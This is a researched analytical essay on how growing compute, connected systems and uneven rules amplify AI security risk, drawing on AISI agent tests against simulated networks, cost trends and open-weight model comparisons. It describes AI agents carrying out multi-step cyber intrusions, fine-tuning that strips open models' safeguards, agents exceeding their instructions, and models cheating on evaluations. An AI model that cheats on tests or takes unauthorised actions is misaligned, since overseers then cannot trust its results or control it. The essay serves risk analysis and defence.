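# How growth in computing power, connectivity and uneven regulation affect AI security risk

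## What an exacerbating factor is, and the argument about AI

AI security risk is the risk of harm from attacks that people carry out with artificial intelligence, from attacks on AI systems, and from AI systems that take actions nobody authorised. According to many assessments, three background conditions make this risk worse: fast growth in computing power, dense connections between digital systems, and rules that differ from one place to another. None of these conditions is itself an attack, so anyone who blames one of them for harm has to explain how it leads to that harm. For example, growth in computing power might increase a bank's losses to fraud because there are more thieves, because they are better equipped, or because a fraud reaches more accounts before somebody notices.

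An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Developers set those numbers by training, a computation they run once over large amounts of data. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model, and providers often count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to act over many steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer cannot later withdraw access. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them.

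### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines a threat as a person, entity, action or occurrence that could cause harm. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves something open to that harm, such as an unpatched server. A consequence is the effect of the event. Analysts commonly measure consequences in human, economic and psychological terms and by the damage to an organisation's mission.

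The same glossary distinguishes a threat, which has both the intent and the capability to do harm, from an adversary, which may have the intent but lack the capability. This matters for AI because a tool that supplies the missing capability turns an adversary into a threat.

To calculate with these terms, DHS treats the threat of a deliberate attack as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, and vulnerability as the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a teaching page from the US emergency management agency, then multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence together. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed the looser statement that risk is some function of the three, and multiplying them has its critics. As a way of keeping track of an argument, though, a product works well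 enough:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. These illustrative figures give 1,000 attempts and 20 successes, so the expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million a year. "Expected" means an average, and a particular year might bring 14 successes or 26. Attackers and attempts together make up the threat, the chance of success is the vulnerability, and the damage is the consequence. The same calculation works for AI agents that overstep their instructions if we count agents in use instead of attackers, and unauthorised actions instead of attempts.

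The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the threefold split to AI and argues that AI may raise all three terms at once, because attackers can do more, more can go unnoticed in complex and opaque systems, and shorter response times make failures harder to contain. The report acknowledges that the split works less well if people lose control of a powerful AI system. The gap in their oversight is then a vulnerability and the system itself becomes a threat, which blurs the line between the two terms.

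### Exacerbating factors and similar ideas

An exacerbating factor is a background condition that makes many threats more likely or more damaging without being a threat itself. It changes the size of the four terms already in the formula rather than adding a fifth. An unlocked door is too local to qualify, since it helps only the people who try that door, and a burglary doesn't qualify because it is an act. Calling something an exacerbating factor means claiming that it makes some term in the formula larger than it would otherwise be, so it is fair to ask which term, and by how much.

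The nearest official term is probably *predisposing condition*, from the risk assessment guidance of NIST, the US standards institute. It means a condition in an organisation or its environment that raises or lowers the likelihood that a threat event, once begun, ends in harm. The definition sensibly includes conditions that lower the likelihood, since better-connected defenders may also respond faster. But it covers only what happens after an attack starts, so it would exclude a condition that doubles the number of attackers.

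A direct cause is the last step before the harm, and a 2018 crash shows how it differs from background conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The disabled brake was the direct cause. The competition and the career pressure were background conditions, which would have pushed other engineers towards other shortcuts.

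Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to argue for a "structural" perspective on risk, alongside the familiar categories of misuse and accident. This perspective considers how a technology shapes people's incentives and surroundings, and how those surroundings shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring about the war even though the trains ran exactly as intended. Their test for a structural risk is whether the level of risk would stay about the same if any single agent behaved differently. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

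Most exacerbating factors would pass the avalanche test, but they are not the same as structural risks. A structural risk is a way for harm to come about, possibly without an attacker, while an exacerbating factor is a condition that increases risks of any kind, including plain theft. It is also hard to limit which risks count as "structural". Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, notes that some researchers regard most AI risks as inherently structural, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

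*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a narrower concept, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor is a situation or event that may not itself threaten humanity's long-term potential but raises the probability of a catastrophe that would, or weakens the ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to build or use weapons of mass destruction. The stakes are much higher than those of a $500,000 fraud. The paper also treats AI as the factor that worsens other dangers, such as nuclear war, whereas the argument about computing power, connectivity and regulation is that they worsen AI-related threats.

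The argument about AI is closest in form to one made in writing on climate security. The Military Advisory Board of CNA, a US research organisation, wrote in 2007 that climate change acts as a "threat multiplier" for instability in volatile regions. It contrasted this with conventional threats, in which a single entity acts in specific ways at specific times. *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) traces how the phrase spread from there through military, policy and academic circles; Goodman had led the board that coined it. The phrase does not indicate how large the effect is. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) collected the structured judgments of experts from several disciplines. They agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but judged other drivers, such as low socioeconomic development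 and weak states, to be substantially more influential. A condition can therefore be called a "threat multiplier" and still be a minor factor, and this could turn out to be true of any of the three conditions in the AI argument.

Writers on AI have their own versions of the idea, and their lists differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "risk amplifiers", including unpredictability, that act on every category of risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing between states and companies, the proliferation of powerful AI to many actors, and dangerous new technologies. Proliferation overlaps with cheap computing power, but racing is a matter of motives and is not covered by computing power, connectivity or regulation. The definition does not require exactly three factors.

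### Three hard cases

In DHS's vocabulary, a large data centre that trains and runs AI models is an asset, meaning something of value, and it may become a target. A badly guarded network inside it is a vulnerability, and a serious one if the centre stores model weights. RAND, a US policy research organisation, argues that an attacker who steals the weights gains a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. The centre itself is not a threat; if a criminal rents time on its machines, the criminal is the threat. A single centre is usually not an exacerbating factor either, because if its owner cancelled the project, attackers elsewhere would have about as much computing power available as before, and the level of risk would stay about the same. A centre with a large share of the world's computing power would be an exception. The exacerbating factor, if there is one, is the growth of total computing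 power, to which each centre adds a little.

The release of an open-weight model is harder to classify because it is a single act that creates a lasting condition: anyone can use the model's capability, and nobody can recall it. Kilian counts the norm of open release among the structural causes of AI risk. He points to research in which basic fine-tuning, a short round of further training, removed all of an open model's safeguards, and he notes that developers have few means of retracting a dangerous version. He also calls open source vital to scientific progress and treats openness as a matter of degree. On the definition above, a release is an exacerbating factor to the extent that it adds something new, so it changes little if an equally capable model is already available for download.

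Openly released model weights can also create vulnerabilities for the people who use them. If a hospital builds its records system on an open model with a hidden flaw, the system inherits that flaw. Open weights also change how much attackers gain from more computing power. An attacker with plenty of compute but no weights has to go through a provider, which can refuse, while an attacker with the weights but no compute cannot run them. Cheap computing and open weights are each more useful to attackers when the other is available, so it is difficult to say how much of any resulting harm is due to either.

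The lack of an AI law in a country is the most contested of the three, and official definitions do little to settle how to classify it. One of NIST's several definitions of "vulnerability" is any condition that enables a threat event to occur, so a missing law counts under that definition. It might also count as a "threat", since one of NIST's definitions of that term covers any circumstance with the potential for adverse effects through an information system. The Federation of American Scientists classifies weaknesses in governance arrangements as vulnerabilities. Under definitions this broad, nearly every exacerbating factor would count as a vulnerability or a threat.

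If a country places no duty on AI developers to secure their systems, that gap is an ordinary vulnerability for the people who live there. For everyone else, it may be a background condition, because attackers or careless developers can work in that country undisturbed. DHS calls this mechanism threat shifting, and gives the example of attackers who may choose another building when barriers go up around one of several neighbouring government buildings. It adds that attackers can often shift without losing time or resources, but when a move does delay them or use up resources, the barrier has some value even though they go elsewhere. The missing law may also change nothing, either because no important attacker or AI developer operates in the country or because other laws already serve the same purpose. Countries without an AI law usually have other laws that apply. In Australia, according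 to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, the critical-infrastructure act already covers AI infrastructure where it serves government or other critical infrastructure, but leaves out the rest.

### What analysts expected in 2018

The idea that AI would enlarge familiar threats predates today's models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported on a 2017 Oxford workshop and looked about five years ahead. They expected that, without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of attacks.

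Their reasoning about expansion fits the loss formula closely. They call an AI system "efficient" if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency brings in attackers who could not previously afford the attack, and scalability lets existing attackers make more attempts. Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a personal message, often posing as a friend or colleague. Each attempt is much more likely to succeed than in ordinary phishing, which relies on a huge number of attempts with a tiny chance of success, but the skilled labour involved limits attackers to a few attempts. If software does the research and writing, the number of attempts and the success rate can rise together.

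Brundage and colleagues named the falling cost of hardware, both computing power and robots, as a force at work alongside progress in AI. They pointed to the Islamic State, which had begun to launch attacks from the air with cheap hobby drones. They also observed that AI software and research findings spread easily, while powerful hardware could remain costly to obtain. If so, the cost of hardware was one of the main things still holding some attackers back, and a fall in its price matters more than it would if software were scarce too. They covered connections between systems in only one form, the possibility that identical AI systems receiving the same input could all fail at once. They left out of scope any harm without malicious intent, such as harm from competitors racing each other into lower safety standards.

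The expectation of more capable attackers has held up fairly well. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*, an account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI attack tools to people with little skill, and a competition in which AI found 77% of the software flaws the organisers had planted. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, cites the same international report for the claim that AI systems can reduce the expertise people need to build biological or chemical weapons. This is good evidence about what attackers can buy and do, but weaker evidence about losses, because a market in tools does not show how often the buyers succeed.

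The new threats have also arrived, at least in the sense that AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 publicly disclosed AI-related software flaws in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Some of that rise presumably comes from there being more AI products and more people examining them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites several studies in which language models could already help with phishing campaigns, much as predicted in 2018. The 2018 prediction that attacks would become harder to attribute is difficult to check, because there is little to count when nobody can trace an attack.

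### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case that growing compute, dense connections and uneven rules make AI-related threats worse comes to this:

1. More compute gives attackers more capability, or creates more attackers.
2. Defences do not keep pace.
3. Connections let one successful attack do more harm.
4. Uneven rules leave gaps that matter.
5. These effects compound.

The premises do not all depend on one another. If defenders keep pace, extra compute in attackers' hands may not increase expected losses. If the number of groups in the example doubles to 200 and their chance of success halves to 1%, the expected loss is still $10 million. Connections could increase the harm even if compute stopped growing. Bales cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and did not involve language models. The claim about compounding is needed only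 for the stronger conclusion that the three conditions together are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Writers often assume the premise about defence without arguing for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported in 2019 that many analysts worried AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders, which is not itself an argument that it would. Brundage and colleagues analysed the long-run balance between attack and defence and said they had not resolved it. Bales sets aside the possibility that AI helps cyber defence more than offence because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his paper is not evidence that defenders will lose.

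Rules have always differed between countries, in tax and shipping as well as in computing. A difference raises AI security risk only if it changes someone's behaviour enough to increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make, their chance of success or the damage they do. It could also lower the risk, if a strict jurisdiction sets a standard that companies follow everywhere.

Conditions can compound in a weak or a strong sense. The weak sense follows directly from the formula. Doubling the number of attempts in the example raises the expected loss from $10 million to $20 million, and so does doubling the damage per success. Doing both raises it to $40 million, $10 million more than adding the two increases would give. In the strong sense, one condition increases the effect of another. This would happen if, for instance, cheap compute let attackers map the links between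 companies and choose the supplier whose failure would hurt the most customers. Damage per success would then rise because of compute and connections jointly, and estimating the effect of each separately would miss the increase. Bales makes a claim of this general kind about AI's harms, that together they will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, though he argues only that it is plausible enough to deserve further study.

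## What growth in computing power gives to attackers

The premise about compute is the easiest of the five to quantify, but most of the figures measure the world's supply of AI chips, and attackers own very little of it. Growth in that supply helps them only if it reaches them in some form, such as cheaper access, better models or longer runs. The growth rate of compute therefore doesn't by itself measure how much attackers gain.

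### How fast compute is growing, and who holds it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

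The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023, just after the first ChatGPT, it was growing by a factor of roughly 6 a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

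The total stock of AI computing power had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It tripled during 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7 times, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. When a stock is new, it can grow faster than the additions to it for a while. If chip makers add 4 units, then 10, then 25, each addition is 2.5 times the last, but the stock goes from 4 to 14 to 39, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times.

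Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed depends on chip memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second, and newer hardware has improved all three. For harm done by agents that overstep their instructions, growth in this capacity is probably more relevant than growth in raw compute. If operators use all the new capacity and the share of agent actions that are unauthorised stays constant, the number of unauthorised actions also grows 4.6-fold in a year.

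AI compute is concentrated in a few companies and in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China despite export controls. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

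Renting is the normal way to get AI compute, for the largest users as well as the smallest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI to 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the stock.

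### Better-equipped attackers, and more of them

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two trends. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computation needed for this sort of image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends should halve the cost about every six and a half months, which fits the ImageNet figures well.

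The model relates money to AI performance through two functions. An amount of money *i* buys an amount of computation *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which produces an AI model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* each year.

On a graph of model performance against training spending, the curve rises from left to right, and a year later the whole curve has moved up and to the left. This shift has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys a better model. In the loss formula, the access effect mostly adds attackers, while the performance effect lets existing attackers make more attempts or succeed more often.

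Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of actor through several rounds of improvement: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large company is the first to train a model with a new capability, dangerous or not. The smaller company trains a model with that capability some time later, and eventually the individual does too. By then, the large company has a better model.

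The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can now barely improve them. Some criminal tools probably have ceilings too. If a fraudulent email already convinces most people who open it, it cannot become much more convincing, so cheap models catch up with expensive ones.

The size of the access effect depends on how attackers' budgets are distributed. In the earlier example, 100 criminal groups with a 2% chance of success caused an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose an AI capability doubles a group's chance of success to 4%, and that 2 of the groups could spend $1 million on it, 10 could spend $100,000, 40 could spend $10,000 and all 100 could spend $1,000. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example.

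| Cost of the capability | Groups that can afford it | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | $10.2 million |
| $100,000 | 10 | $11 million |
| $10,000 | 40 | $14 million |
| $1,000 | 100 | $20 million |

The first tenfold fall in cost adds $0.8 million to the expected loss. The third adds more, $6 million, because most groups have small budgets. A fourth fall would add nothing from these groups, since they would all already have the capability. It might draw in people who had never considered this kind of crime, but nobody has a good count of them.

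At the ImageNet rate, the cost of training falls tenfold in a little under two years. But few attackers train their own models. Most pay for inference, and Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slow end of that range, each step down the table would take only about a year.

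Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor's spending stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, and both trends widen their lead. The third assumption matters most for attackers, because someone who could never train a frontier model can pay to use one, download a released one or steal one.

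### What a larger token budget buys

An attacker can use more compute with the same model by letting it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best evidence on how much this helps. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One imitated a company's network and took 32 steps to compromise fully, and the other imitated an industrial control system and took seven.

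Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to achieve this. Newer models made a larger difference. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, no model completed more than three of the seven steps.

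Those results were out of date within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. The tests are easier than real attacks in some respects, because the model starts with a foothold inside a small network that nobody is defending. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that adding AI defenders to similar simulations cut attackers' success rates from 41–100% to 0–55%.

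AISI has also worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, on shorter and more self-contained tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular found the same pattern with a limit of 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result.

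The runs were inexpensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

### Exponential compute, roughly linear success

Across AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the effect with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. This 25-fold increase in budget is about 4.64 doublings, so the 25-point gain is about 5.4 points per doubling. The table below fills in the budgets between these two and adds the average number of tokens an attacker would use per success.

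| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21.2% | 76 million |
| 32 million | 26.5% | 121 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

If an attacker's budget *B* grows by a factor *g* each year, the success rate *s* after *t* years is

*s* = *s*₀ + 5.4 × log₂(*g*) × *t*

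where *s*₀ is the success rate at the start. The formula describes a straight line. With a budget that grows 2.5 times a year, the hypothetical model gains about 7 points a year, and with one that grows 4.6 times a year it gains about 12. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces roughly linear growth in success, and only until success nears 100% or the model runs into tasks it cannot do at any budget. The early doublings also matter most in relative terms. Going from 5% to 10.4% doubles the expected loss, while going from 25% to 30% adds a fifth.

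The last column of the table shows that short attempts of 2 to 4 million tokens work best for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is and can try as often as they like. Long runs cost more than four times as much per success, but they make sense for an attacker who wants one particular target or can make only a few attempts before somebody notices. The table overstates the advantage of short attempts because it treats every attempt as an independent draw. In practice, a short run never solves some tasks however often the model repeats it, as with the 8% that needed more than 10 million tokens. On hard tasks, Irregular's preferred measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as the extra tokens go into runs that have already failed.

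Extra compute does not help with every kind of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual test settings. Each model could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it received no feedback. The main experiment covered six models and five public tests, with five attempts per task in each condition. The budgets and average gains below come from the paper, and the gain per doubling is calculated from them.

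| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
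| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores seem to gain little from extra compute only because the usual budget was already close to the largest one. All six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. HealthBench scores showed no real gain from 600 times the compute, and SWE-Bench Pro scores had also more or less levelled off by 16 million tokens. The mathematics figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

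Hacking seems to be among the tasks that benefit most from letting models use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's data on 71 short cyber tasks, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early and Mythos Preview had little room left to improve.

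Feedback is a plausible reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. An intruder usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, whereas a model giving medical advice in a test conversation gets no such signal. If feedback is the reason, extra compute should help less with attacks whose results are slow or ambiguous, such as a fraud that depends on winning someone's trust over weeks.

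Running a model for longer can also make its results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports on five models that had to keep working until they had used up a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and a few fluctuated or declined from the start. An attacker could avoid some of this by stopping the model early, but would have to know when to stop it.

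### Longer tasks

The straight line is partly a result of how the tests work. AISI's tasks vary greatly in how long they would take a person, and the longer ones need far more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a task that takes a person a minute needs roughly thousands of tokens, an hour's work needs millions and a week's work needs billions. Each doubling of the token budget makes a further share of the tasks feasible, so the success rate rises steadily.

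Compute has a stronger effect on how long a task a model can finish. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's collection in May was 12 hours. Task length grew less than proportionally with the budget, but an attack that needs two days of skilled work may be worth much more to a criminal than one that needs two hours.

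The length of task that models can handle is growing even on a fixed budget. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

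AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and asking for estimates on the rest. It gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, few experts have worked through them, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the task collection can no longer measure the strongest models properly. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is dropped from the data. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about precise success rates.

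Other groups' results are similar. AISI calculates that software task results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling every 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

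It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from compute. Every model had the same token budget, so longer runs cannot explain the growth, and the models themselves must have improved. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is surely part of the reason, but better algorithms and data also contribute, and these tests do not separate their effects. The total effect of compute includes its contribution to training better models as well as what a longer run adds to an existing one.

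### Small models on ordinary hardware

Many crimes don't require a frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines what people can do with models of under 30 billion parameters, which run on consumer machines. Puri averaged the scores on six tests for each of over 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

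Puri then estimated the compute needed for a set of harmful campaigns, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Each estimate began from a real case, such as the automated accounts active around the Brexit vote, which produced roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Puri broke the case down into text, audio and images, measured the compute needed to generate each on an Nvidia V100 (a data-centre chip several generations old), and ran simulations to allow for uncertainty about the details. For every campaign, most of the estimated range was within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the upper estimates.

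Puri found that common academic and business workloads, such as predicting protein structures, took more compute than any of the campaigns. A single academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Any compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the research before it stopped the campaigns. The same problem affects laws that set their thresholds by training compute.

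The study measures whether an attacker could generate the material, not whether it would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns, and that developers may tune models to do well on tests without making them more useful. Experiments on people provide some evidence that such material can work. Models as small as 7 billion parameters have been more persuasive on political topics than a human control group, and people recognise faked faces from one small image generator only about 60% of the time. The crime statistics that Puri cites are weaker evidence because they rarely show which model, if any, the criminals used.

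If these results are right, they partly weaken the argument about compute. A campaign that already runs on one old chip gains little from having 2.5 times as many new chips in the world. Hardware growth has already had most of its effect on access to this kind of crime, but the quality of small models is still changing. Developers use large amounts of compute to train these models, so growth in computing power now helps these attackers mainly by improving the models they use.

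The effect is also hard to find in ordinary people's experience. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But two polls of individuals, three months apart, would easily miss a rise in attacks on companies, and they cover nothing after September.

### Brute computation

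Code-breaking is the clearest example of how more computing power makes attackers more capable. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is no harder to break than splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure their progress by factoring numbers from a published list. In 2020 a team factored one of these, the 829-bit RSA-250, using about 2,700 core-years of computation (a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year).

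By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, or somewhat over 500,000 core-years. That is probably within reach of very well-resourced organisations, and some old equipment still uses keys of this length. Progress here doesn't plateau or depend on luck, so 200 times the work needs 200 times the machines or 200 times the time. AI agents might also help by doing the skilled programming needed to run such calculations efficiently on graphics chips. Brute force is still far from breaking modern encryption. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit key, the common standard today, takes around a billion times more work than a 1,024-bit one, and a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year would need more than two decades to make up the difference.

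### If a few firms own the chips

One could argue that this growth does little to help attackers. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a criminal gang cannot build a data center like Colossus 2.

Attackers need very little compute, however. The 100 groups in the earlier example together make 1,000 attempts a year. If each attempt were a 50-million-token run at AISI's average price of $10, the year's attacks would cost $10,000, against an expected loss to the victims of $10 million. Real attacks may well need longer runs than test tasks do, but even at ten times the price the total would be only $100,000. Each group would then spend $1,000 a year, about the price of a laptop, and could rent the compute like anyone else.

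Firms that own chips, or rent them to run closed models, can refuse to serve an attacker. Open-weight models remove that check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated company network, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

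Epoch AI's October index of cyber ability puts a later version of the same model 6 to 7 months behind, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish, without human help, is no longer limited to a few closed models. It also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which observed in March that attacks by models at the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

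Open models are also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was weaker on this test, so part of the saving reflects its lower performance.

A third route is theft. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the parameters of the most capable models. Attackers would still need a lot of hardware to run a stolen model, so this route is limited to those with more resources, who also stand to gain the most from a frontier model.

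The objection is stronger for the most advanced capabilities. Only a handful of firms can train a new frontier model, so they will usually be the first to discover its dangerous capabilities. For some months, they can also decide who uses it. Prices may not always fall for attackers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and in a shortage a criminal has to outbid legitimate customers for the same chips. But a delay of 4 to 7 months is short compared with the years many organisations take to replace old systems, and it helps only if defenders with early access to the stronger models use the time.

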